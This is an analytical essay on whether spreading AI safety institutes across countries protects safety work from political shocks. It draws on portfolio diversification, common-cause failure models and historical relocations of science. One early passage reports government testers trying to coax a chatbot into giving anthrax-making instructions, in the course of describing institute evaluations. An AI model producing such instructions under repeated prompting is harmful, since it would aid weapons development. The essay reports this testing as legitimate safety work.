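# Whether spreading AI safety institutions across countries protects them from political shocks

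## What AI safety capacity is and where it sits

AI safety is the field of research and public policy that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and tries to reduce them. The risks include cyberattacks, AI that helps people build biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Since 2023, more than ten governments have set up bodies to do this work. The best known of these bodies, and most of the companies whose models they test, are in the United States and Britain.

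If one of those two governments turned against AI safety work, it could close its institute, stop its grants, refuse visas to foreign researchers, or forbid companies to show unreleased models to outsiders. Some work would continue elsewhere, but how much would depend on what other countries already had and whether they could keep using it without that government's consent. A political shock is a sudden change of government policy that removes or redirects the means of doing safety work. A jurisdictional hedge is an arrangement that places those means under several governments, so that a shock in one country leaves the rest working.

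### The five parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity is whatever a country or an institution needs in order to study, test and reduce risks from advanced AI. It has five parts:

- People: researchers who design tests, engineers who build and run them, and officials who can explain the results to a minister.
- Money: public budgets, private grants and company spending.
- Mandate: the legal or political instruction that lets a public body do the work and sets the risks it looks at.
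- Model access: permission to use the models, including pre-release access, which is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before the public gets it.
- Computing power: the chips, owned or rented, on which tests and experiments run.

Official lists of countries with safety programmes tend to cover the first three. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a rating of countries, measures research capacity by criteria such as a national research institution, dedicated government funding, a public risk report since 2024, domestic papers and participation in joint international work. A country could meet all of these without ever having tested a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) before release. The number of countries with a programme is therefore larger, perhaps much larger, than the number that could do another country's testing.

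### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models or funds research on their risks, whatever its current name. Most early institutes prioritized model evaluation, standards and international coordination, according to *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an overview by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the evaluation practices that institutes in ten jurisdictions agree on. Before building a test, evaluators should decide what question it will answer, for instance whether a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. They then choose between measuring the best performance that skilled prompting can draw out of the model, which they call elicitation, and measuring how it performs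 in ordinary use. Afterwards they check the transcripts for faults, estimate the uncertainty, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The institutes have not settled how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, or how much of a dangerous finding to share.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Malaysian paper The Star, describes four experts in a London government building trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they turned to their own algorithm.

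The UK institute gives its results to the developer. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that these were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes Inspect, testing software that anyone can use. It cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, so its influence depends on companies agreeing to let it in and acting on what it finds.

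### From Bletchley to the International Network

Britain held the first major summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 and founded its AI Safety Institute that November. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months hiring people who could evaluate frontier models. Carter reported in *UK Launches “World’s First” AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test models before and after release for harms ranging from bias to a complete loss of human control. The United States set up its own institute the same year.

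At a second summit, held in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Around the same time, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the UK institute would expand overseas and, BusinessCloud reported, tied the expansion to an alliance with the United States. The two largest national efforts were therefore partners from early on, which helps joint work but less clearly protects against political shocks.

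The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) named four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members only "plan to" do things, "as appropriate", and nothing in the text obliges one member to take over work that another has dropped.

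Membership is also a poor sign of capacity. Kenya is the only African member, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the only one of the ten that had not already established a dedicated institute. The paper proposes an institute for the whole continent. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes since the launch. The British and American bodies and the Network itself have since dropped "safety" from their names.

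### How concentrated the field is

No published count covers the people, money and computing power devoted to AI safety in each country. The most systematic measure counts research papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to pick out articles on AI safety from a very large collection of academic work. ETO's *AI safety* page gives the results for 2019 to 2024, crediting a country with an article if at least one author works at an organisation there.

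| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% |

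On this measure, the United States and Britain together account for at most a quarter of the articles and a little over a third of the most-cited ones. Of the ten organisations that publish the most, seven are American, two are Chinese, one is German and none is British.

The figures are rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a post on the previous edition, explains that the project uses a "very broad definition" of safety, that its model sometimes picks out the wrong articles, and that it reads only English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published solely in Chinese. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work. The previous edition, covering 2018 to 2023, gave the United States 30% of about 45,000 articles, or some 13,500. The later edition, covering 2019 to 2024, gives it fewer articles, although American output was growing. Most of the fall from 30% to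 21% must therefore come from changes in the data or the method rather than from American decline.

Under a narrower definition of the field, more of it is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated in September 2025 that AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, roughly 600 of them in technical work. Its author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each headcount from the organisation's website. The list gives no locations, but its three largest technical teams, which make up a fifth of the technical total, are the UK institute in London, Anthropic in San Francisco and METR, an independent testing organisation, in Berkeley. A researcher at one listed centre objected that the method misses many academics and Chinese groups, and said the centre had about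 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed. The count is better evidence about the English-speaking community that calls itself AI safety than about everyone doing the work.

Job advertisements show how few public bodies recruit people who can run tests, which the other counts miss. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed the AI safety and security openings that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Public institutions posted 386 of them, of which 215 came from the UK institute. Most of the rest were in the United States and Britain, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. The UK institute also posted 45 of the 60 public openings that asked for both research and software engineering. Many governments would never advertise on this job board, and one posting may represent several hires,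 but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own.

The evidence on cities is only informed opinion. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post that argues for spreading the field out, says most of its talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. The post raises the concern that this clustering breeds groupthink, and says the British and Californian communities already differ enough to improve each other's work. It also concedes that people may be so much more productive near one another that drawing them away from the main centres does net harm. The UK institute's history gives that concession some support. The institute hired from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and from other leading companies, and CEPA credits those hires with helping to win the companies' trust. A government without a frontier developer nearby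 would find it hard to do the same.

Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. The United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5 to 6%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. Those shares cover all uses of AI. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the imbalance matters most for research that requires training or modifying large models.

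In spring 2026, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, commissioned a survey of the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field, which may provide a fuller picture. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by the contractor who gathered the data, explains that such totals are hard to pin down because some people hold posts at several organisations and many organisations spend only part of their budget on AI.

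### Four routes for a political shock

A political shock can affect AI safety institutions through their mandates, their funding, the movement of people or access to models. Some of these effects spread further than others beyond the country where the shock begins.

A government can change an institute's mandate quickly and at almost no expense. It can keep the staff and budget but tell the institute to look at other risks, so a headcount taken before and after would show no loss. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that a US executive order in 2025 rescinded earlier AI directives in favour of a policy of American dominance and fewer regulatory barriers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the mandate of Britain's institute within 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security.

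Government budget cuts affect public institutes and the universities and charities that depend on grants. Company safety teams are better protected because government provides only a small share of AI funding. Stanford HAI puts US government spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private US investment in AI in 2025 alone. Cuts to public funding would therefore leave a larger share of safety work with the companies that build the models, even if the total number of researchers hardly changed.

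Visa rules affect where people can work, so one country's loss may be another's gain. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That figure covers all AI scholars, not just those working on safety, and the decline has more than one cause. People who stay away from the United States don't necessarily go to Europe, either. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026) that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent, while the rest of Asia rose and Europe faltered.

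A political shock in one country is most likely to affect institutes in others through their access to models. An American budget cut would not reduce the UK institute's funding, but an American order that stopped companies from sharing models with foreigners would immediately halt part of its testing. The UK institute has pre-release agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which are American or American-owned. Other institutes have less access to lose. According to CEPA, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from general release in 2026 as too dangerous. Other institutes outside the United States therefore lacked access to that model even without a political shock.

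Computing power has no separate route. An institute loses it along with the money that rents it, or through export rules on chips.

### What a hedge could be for

People who favour spreading institutions across countries can mean different things by "protection", and evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others.

The most demanding aim is to keep work going during the shock itself. This requires another country to perform a function that the damaged body has stopped performing, and it is not enough for that country's own institute to exist or to grow. All five parts of capacity must be in place before the shock, because a test meant to inform a release decision is much less useful after the decision is made. The UK institute published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of getting access, and a government that began hiring only after a shock could not work nearly that fast.

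A country has more time to take in displaced people, but it needs vacancies, salaries, visas and people who are willing to come. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that mid-career researchers often cannot move even to another city. The few public postings outside the United States and Britain suggest that, so far, most governments would have little to offer those who could move.

A hedge might also only preserve knowledge until political conditions improve. This kind needs the least, just published methods, open software, and enough people who remember how to use them. It depends little on the companies' goodwill, and some of it already exists. For example, a team in Nairobi or Seoul can download Inspect today and practise on models whose weights are public. But the methods would become outdated as new models diverged from old ones, and the faster that happened, the sooner they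 would lose their value. Knowledge that could restart the work after one year might be of little use after five.

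## What the theory of diversification says about safety institutions

Diversification means dividing a holding among several assets so that no single loss takes all of it. The economist Harry Markowitz worked out the mathematics in 1952 for investors choosing shares, but the formulas apply to anything that can lose value by chance. Here the asset is a safety institute, and its value is how much of its capacity still works after some period, say ten years.

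### How correlation reduces the number of institutes that count

Suppose that n institutes hold equal shares of the world's safety capacity. The amount that survives at each one depends partly on chance and has variance s², the average squared distance from the mean. The correlation r measures how closely the amounts at two institutes move together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. For simplicity, let every pair have the same r.

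The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². This gives:

Variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The part with n in it shrinks as institutes join. The other part, s²r, stays the same however many there are.

A set of m unrelated institutes would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of institutes, which is how many unrelated ones would be equally steady:

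Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, five institutes count as about 1.7 and ten count as 1.8. However many there are, they never count as more than 1/r, which is 2. *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* (Medo, Yeung and Zhang, 2008) derives the same formula and applies it to the 30 companies of the Dow Jones share index. The average correlation between those shares was 0.32, so the 30 counted as about three. The effective number also fell during financial crises.

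Medo and colleagues also show that the effective numbers of unrelated groups add up. A sixth institute with the same correlation of 0.5 to the others would raise the total only from 1.67 to 1.71, while a sixth that was unrelated to them could raise it to 2.67 if capacity were divided in the best proportions. A new institute in a country whose politics follow a different course could therefore add more protection against political shocks than several new ones among close allies.

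The capacities of two institutes can even be negatively correlated. If one country's institute hired researchers whom another had dismissed, its capacity would rise as the other's fell, and their combined capacity would be steadier than that of two unrelated institutes. Policy changes that countries share raise the correlation. The British and American institutes changed their names in similar ways, which suggests a positive correlation but doesn't show how strong it is.

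Unequal size lowers the effective number further. When sizes differ, H, the sum of the squared shares, replaces 1/n in the variance formula, and the effective number becomes 1 / (r + (1 − r)H). Five equal institutes have an H of 0.2. If one held 60% of capacity and the other four held 10% each, H would be 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. The five would then count as 2.5 institutes if they were unrelated (r = 0), and as 1.4 if r were 0.5. The real shares are unknown, but the UK institute's lead in public job postings suggests that they are far from equal. The ten members of the International Network could easily amount to fewer than two institutes by this measure.

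### When spreading is worth its cost

Spreading safety institutes across countries can make total capacity steadier, but it doesn't raise the expected total. If every country has the same chance p of losing its institute, the expected fraction of capacity that survives is 1 − p, whether that capacity sits in one country or in twenty. This holds however correlated the losses are, because the expected total is the sum of each country's expected capacity. If some countries are safer than others, putting all the capacity in the safest one gives the largest expected total.

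Spreading safety institutions across countries helps only if losing all safety capacity does more than twice the harm of losing half. That seems plausible, because a surviving team can train new people and test the most important models first, whereas if no team survives, the work has to start again.

The square root is a simple way to express this. Let total capacity be 1, and let the value of any amount of capacity be its square root, so that half the capacity provides 71% of the value. Suppose each centre has a 20% chance of total loss over the period, a figure chosen only for illustration. A single centre holding all the capacity then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.

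Now divide the same capacity among five independent centres:

| Centres surviving | Probability | Value (square root of capacity) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3277 | 1.000 | 0.3277 |
| 4 | 0.4096 | 0.894 | 0.3664 |
| 3 | 0.2048 | 0.775 | 0.1586 |
| 2 | 0.0512 | 0.632 | 0.0324 |
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.447 | 0.0029 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 0.89. Expected capacity is still 80%, but the chance of losing everything has fallen from one in five to about one in 3,000.

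Dispersal also reduces output. Let c be the fraction lost. The five centres are then worth 0.888 × √(1 − c), which equals the single centre's 0.80 when c is about 0.19. On these assumptions, dispersal is worthwhile as long as it reduces output by no more than about 19%.

The largest loss of efficiency worth accepting depends on the risk. If each centre had only a 5% chance of being lost, having five independent centres would justify an efficiency loss of just under 5%. With the square root as the measure of value, even an unlimited number of independent centres can't justify an efficiency loss greater than p, the chance of losing each centre. Someone who thinks the political danger is small should therefore accept only a small loss of efficiency to guard against it.

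The choice of the square root also matters, because some tasks need most of the capacity at once. Suppose that a thorough test of a new frontier model took at least four fifths of the world's present capacity. A single centre could do it with a probability of 0.80. Five independent centres could do it only if at least four survived, which has a probability of 0.74, so spreading the capacity would make the test less likely. But if one surviving team is enough to preserve the methods, having five independent centres raises the probability of success from 0.80 to more than 0.999. Dispersal is therefore much more useful for preserving knowledge than for doing the lost centres' work during a shock, unless the surviving centres have room to expand quickly.

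### Common causes

The example makes the most favourable assumption, that the five centres fail independently. Reliability engineers install spare valves and sensors so that a plant stays safe when one breaks, but they have long known that a single event can disable the spares too, which they call a common-cause failure.

In 1975, K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of common cause failures, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, where the beta factor β is the fraction of the component's failures caused by events that disable every component in the group.

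Even a small β can matter a great deal. The slides give the average chance that two safety channels, either of which would be enough, are both out of action when something goes wrong:

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Here τ is the time between inspections. If λτ is 0.02 and β is 0.1, the independent part is about 0.0001 and the shared part is 0.001. About 90% of the danger comes from the 10% of failures that the channels share. A third channel would shrink the independent part but would not change the shared part.

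The same split can be applied to the five centres, with each centre's total risk still 20% but half of it coming from a common cause. There is then a 10% chance that one event closes all five. If that event does not happen, each centre has a separate 11.1% chance of closing, for a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. The expected value falls to 0.8455 and the highest acceptable cost to about 10%.

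| Share of risk from a common cause | Chance of losing all five centres | Expected value | Highest acceptable cost of dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.8879 | 19% |
| 25% | 5% | 0.8671 | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.8455 | 10% |
| 75% | 15% | 0.8232 | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.8000 | 0% |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a typical beta factor (β) of between 1% and 10% for well-designed spare equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. A 1987 checklist that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce gives only 30% even when every answer is the worst possible. A β of 50% would be alarming in a gas plant, but safety institutes have more in common than a pair of well-separated valves. They test the same companies' models, often with the same software, and many of their governments are allies.

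Engineers also distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several components to that cause. An American order restricting access to models would be a root cause, and the institutes' reliance on American models would be the coupling factor. Other governments can do little about such an order, but they can make their institutes less reliant on American models.

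Common-cause failures exclude cascades, in which one failure causes the next. If a government closed its institute because Washington had closed its own, that would be a cascade. The immediate loss is the same, but a cascade takes time, so a government that expected one could protect its institute by law or agree to a longer-term budget before the pressure arrived.

The chance of losing every institute depends on more than r for each pair. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of shared failure that make the same predictions for any pair of components. With 30 components and a pairwise beta factor of 50%, the average number lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models. In one model, some shocks destroy every component, and components otherwise fail one at a time. In another, no component fails alone, but frequent shocks each destroy about half of the remaining components.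 Spreading institutes across countries would help against shocks that destroy about half, since some institutes would usually survive, but not against a shock that destroys them all.

### When every institute needs the same permission

When components are in parallel, they can replace one another, so a system works as long as one of them does. If they are in series, all of them must work. The five parts of a single institute's safety capacity are in series. If each part had a 95% chance of lasting through the period, independently of the others, the institute would have a 77% chance of keeping all five.

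Dispersal puts several such institutes in parallel. But if all of them need one government's permission to see the models, that permission stands in series with the whole group. Let A be the probability that permission is available, and let each institute have an independent probability a of working. Then:

Probability that at least one institute can test = A × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

The part in brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so the whole can never exceed A. With A at 90% and a at 80%, one institute gives 72%, two give 86%, and five give just under 90%. More institutes would add almost nothing. Increasing A to 95% would raise the result for five institutes to nearly 95%.

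*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google's engineers handle the same problem in online services. A service cannot be more available than the things it critically depends on, so Google's rule of thumb is that each of these should fail only a tenth as often as the service itself is allowed to. A dependency used by several layers of the system counts only once. By that logic, institutes in Tokyo, Seoul and London that all rely on permission from Washington share a single dependency, and the reliability of that permission limits what they can do together.

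The interruptions of access to American models in 2026 are a case of serial dependence, which funding more institutes would not solve. Engineers deal with such dependence by finding a second source or arranging a fallback that gives poorer service until the first source returns. For a safety institute, a second source would be a capable developer outside American control. A fallback would be models with downloadable weights, which the institute could keep testing, though they might be weaker than the models it had lost access to.

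### Lost scale, duplication and thin evidence

The largest part of the cost c, which has so far been a free parameter, may be the productivity that people lose by working apart. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* raised this worry, and *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* gives it some empirical support. The second paper reports, citing Moretti (2021), that inventors in large American technology clusters produce more patents each because the clusters make them more productive, not because better inventors move there.

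If doubling a centre's size raises output per person by about 9%, dividing one centre into five reduces output by 19%, which cancels the whole benefit of diversification when the centres' risks are independent. If half the risk comes from a common cause, an effect of about 5% is enough to cancel it. Neither figure is large, and someone who believes in clusters could reasonably think the true effect is bigger. But patents are a loose guide to safety research, and the calculation assumes that the new centres take people from the old one. A centre in London would not shrink if Canada hired researchers who would never have moved there.

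Duplicated work is another drawback of spreading institutes across countries. Five institutes need five secure computer systems and five sets of managers, and may write five versions of the same test. They could divide the subjects among themselves, with one testing for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, but this would remove much of the protection. If each of five subjects had only one institute, and each institute had an independent 20% chance of closing, the chance of keeping all five subjects would be 33%. Assigning a subject to two institutes cuts the chance of losing it from 20% to 4%, so some duplication is necessary for protection. Sharing software and written methods would weaken the protection less than dividing the subjects, although an error in the shared software would affect every institute.

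Independence also limits how much institutions can help each other. Treynor and colleagues note that when Google isolates its Australian servers from its North American ones, the Australian servers can no longer use spare North American capacity. Similarly, institutes that lend each other staff or rely on each other's results get more done in stable times but are more exposed when one of them fails.

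A centre may also be too small to work at all. If a useful testing team needed 30% of the world's present capacity, five equal centres would produce nothing, while three could all function. Most of the benefit of spreading capacity comes from the first few centres. In the independent example, two centres have an expected value of 0.866 and three have 0.881, compared with 0.888 for five. Moving from one centre to three therefore provides about 92% of the gain from moving to five. This favours a few institutes of workable size in countries with unrelated politics over many small ones.

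The theory's weakest part, when applied to politics, is the numbers that go into it. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that even engineers generally know a lot about how often components fail but very little about how often they fail together. The nuclear industry has pooled international data on shared failures since 1994, whereas the oldest safety institutes date from 2023. Even three years without a joint shock would be weak evidence that such shocks are rare, because if the chance were 20% a year, three years would still pass without one about half the time.

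One response is to score the institutes on what they have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen list checklists and expert judgement as ways to set β when data are lacking, though they report criticism that the scores in one standard checklist seem arbitrary. A political version could ask whether the institutes depend on the same developers, the same funders and governments with the same outlook, though the result would be an informed guess.

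In a simulation by Medo and colleagues, investors who underestimated a correlation of 0.2 did far worse than those who overestimated it by a similar amount. Those who assumed it was zero staked too much and could even lose money over time. A government makes the same mistake if it lets its own institute run down because it believes other countries have enough institutes, so it is safer to guess that r is high. But a higher estimate of r also reduces how much dispersal is worth spending on, which favors cheap hedges over ambitious ones.

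### Hedging inside one country

A country can also spread its capacity at home, across political parties, funders and legal forms. This keeps people close together, so it should sacrifice less scale than spreading them across countries. Treynor and colleagues warn that distance doesn't reliably make failures independent, and that several different systems near one another may be safer than copies of one system far apart. By that reasoning, a government agency, a university centre and a charity in the same city could protect capacity better than three similar agencies in countries whose governments tend to change course together.

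Unlike the other hedges, support from several parties makes a shock less likely. In the worked example, halving a single centre's risk from 20% to 10% raises its expected value to 0.90, slightly more than five independent centres achieve at the original risk. If an agreement between the main parties could do that, it would bring a large benefit for little effort. But such an agreement is hard to enforce on a future government, and the parties could change their minds together.

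An organisation with income from the state, foundations and customers can survive losing one of them, provided the others can replace what it paid for. These sources may be less independent than they look. Donors whose wealth comes from technology companies, for example, might all give less after the same fall in share prices.

An institution's legal form mainly protects its mandate. A minister can usually redirect a unit inside a ministry without new legislation, while a body established by statute is harder to abolish or reassign. Universities and charities can choose what they study, but they lack a state agency's authority and may not have its access to classified information about weapons, so they can't fully replace one.

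The table shows how each of these hedges applies to the four routes by which a political shock can reach an institute. The entries are inferred from how each hedge works, not from measured effects.

| Hedge | Change of mandate | Budget cut | Visa rules | Loss of model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from several parties | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely, if the parties agree on visas | Less likely at home; no effect on foreign orders |
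| Several funders | Little protection | Strong protection | None | None |
| Several legal forms | Strong protection | Some protection | Little protection | Little protection |
| Several countries | Strong protection, if their politics differ | Strong protection | Some protection, if people can move | None, if all need the same permission |

The common-cause model gives a rough value for a domestic hedge. Suppose half of a country's risk came from decisions about a particular agency, such as its budget or mandate, and half from national orders that bind everyone. Five separate domestic bodies would then match the 50% row of the earlier table and be worth up to 10% of output. They might cost much less than that if they shared a city and a pool of staff. The other half of the risk would remain, since a visa rule or an export order applies to charities as much as to ministries. Only capacity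 under another government can reduce that half. For model access, that government's institute must also be able to see the models without the first government's consent.

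## What past relocations of science under political pressure show

After a political shock, researchers and sometimes whole institutions leave a country and resume their work elsewhere. The diversification formulas omit this because they assume that capacity stays where it is and either survives or disappears. Economists have studied several such moves, mostly by counting papers and patents. Their results give some idea of how much capacity a move preserves, who benefits, and how long the benefits take.

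### The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" into retirement. The law covered university staff, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the dismissals spread to Austrian universities.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effect of these dismissals with that of wartime bombing, which destroyed university buildings but left most departments with their staff. A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

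The usual lesson that people matter more than buildings depends on what the buildings contain. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) found that after adverse events in research laboratories, scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered, while those who lost equipment and materials they had created for a particular purpose suffered a lasting fall in output. For a safety institute, rented chips would be generic, but its own tests for dangerous abilities and its records of how earlier models performed on them would be specialised. A team can easily copy most of these tests and records before a shock, unless secrecy rules forbid it.

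*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises related work by Waldinger on why the damage in Germany lasted. Departments that had dismissed scientists later hired weaker ones, which explains the decline better than any harm to the colleagues who stayed. A safety institute could suffer the same way if good candidates stopped applying, even after its budget had recovered.

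According to the same paper, 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and postdoctoral fellows at German and Austrian universities lost their posts between 1933 and 1941. Twenty-six of them later worked in the United States, 26 in Britain, and six in Latin America, the next most common destination.

To measure what the United States gained, Moser and colleagues sorted chemical patents into 166 technology classes. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these classes, and other German chemists in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own patents, rose about 31% more in the émigré classes than in the others.

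The émigrés might have joined fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have known they would need to leave. It gave an increase of 71%. The estimates became less precise when the calculation accounted for each class's earlier trend, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

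Although Germany's loss was immediate, the American gain was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, some 20 years after the dismissals, when many of the émigrés were retiring. The gain came mainly from new inventors who entered the émigrés' fields, since established American inventors did not become more productive.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

Skilled immigrants don't always enlarge a field. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran traced 29,392 American and 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had published before the Soviet Union collapsed. Of the Soviet group, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for the Soviet mathematicians who stayed.

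Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades and specialised in different subjects, so after 1991 some Americans faced many new competitors while others faced almost none. Borjas and Doran measured the overlap by the correlation between each American's earlier fields and those of Soviet mathematicians. Going from no correlation to a perfect one reduced an American's output between 1992 and 2008 by about 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in those years. This is not the typical loss, since even among the ten most prolific Americans the highest correlation was 0.63.

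The total number of papers hardly changed. Based on their earlier record, the established American mathematicians would have published about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published about 8,870, and the émigrés added 370, for a total of about 9,240. This is slightly below the prediction, but the difference could be due to chance.

The émigrés did well, and their students went on to publish more than other students at the same universities. Americans in the same fields lost out, especially young ones without permanent posts, many of whom stopped publishing. If anything, the Americans' losses were larger after 2000 than in the 1990s.

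Universities had not created enough posts for everyone. The number of full-time doctoral faculty in American departments that awarded mathematics PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between the 1990–91 and 1994–95 academic years. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all 54 refused.

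The Soviet arrivals brought knowledge that had not spread through published work. English translations of many Soviet journals had existed since 1949, but the share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after the Soviet Union collapsed. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had asked American colleagues about one problem for 20 years before a Soviet visitor could help him.

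The chemistry and mathematics results conflict less than they seem to. The newcomers did not make established researchers more productive in either field. But new people could enter American chemistry, perhaps because companies as well as universities hired chemists, while the number of mathematics posts stayed almost fixed. A government that admitted displaced safety researchers without funding new posts could end up replacing its own young researchers with foreign ones, leaving the world's total capacity no larger.

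### Scientists cut off from foreign research

A political shock can also stop knowledge from crossing borders even when scientists stay in their own countries. This is closer to what a safety institute would face if another government cut off its access to models.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the split between the Allies and the Central Powers in the First World War. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After it, Allied scientists kept German colleagues out of many international conferences in a boycott that lasted until June 1926. Before the war, one German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

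The share of citations that went to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85%. Hostility alone would have reduced citations to that camp's older research too, but those did not fall. Scientists still used the older work they already knew, but they were missing newer research.

Iaria and colleagues then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had relied on research at home. American biochemists, for instance, had depended far more on German work than American biologists had. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 33% relative to the biologists'. This comparison removes disruption that affected everyone equally, and the result held after also accounting for war deaths and fighting on a country's territory.

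The fields that had relied most on enemy research had still not regained their relative position in 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists lost the most output.

No country clearly gained, though scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland and the Netherlands kept citing foreign research as much as before. Scientists who had relied on research from countries on their own side seem to have lost about half as much as those who had relied on research from enemy countries, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss.

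For safety institutes, the closest equivalent to the top 1% of papers is the newest frontier models. If this parallel holds, the best work of institutes that lost access to those models would suffer most, and older methods would not make up for the loss. The neutral countries' experience also gives some support for placing an institute in a country that both sides of a dispute still trust.

### Institutions that moved

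Whole institutions have moved too. Nobody has measured the results as carefully, but these cases show more of the practical steps.

In June 1940, as France fell, the League of Nations in Geneva was almost surrounded by Axis territory. Three research institutions in Princeton, New Jersey, invited its technical staff to work there. Alexander Loveday, who directed the League's economic work, arrived in August with a small team. With support from the Rockefeller Foundation, they kept publishing economic statistics and studied post-war policy until the United Nations took over the League's work in 1946.

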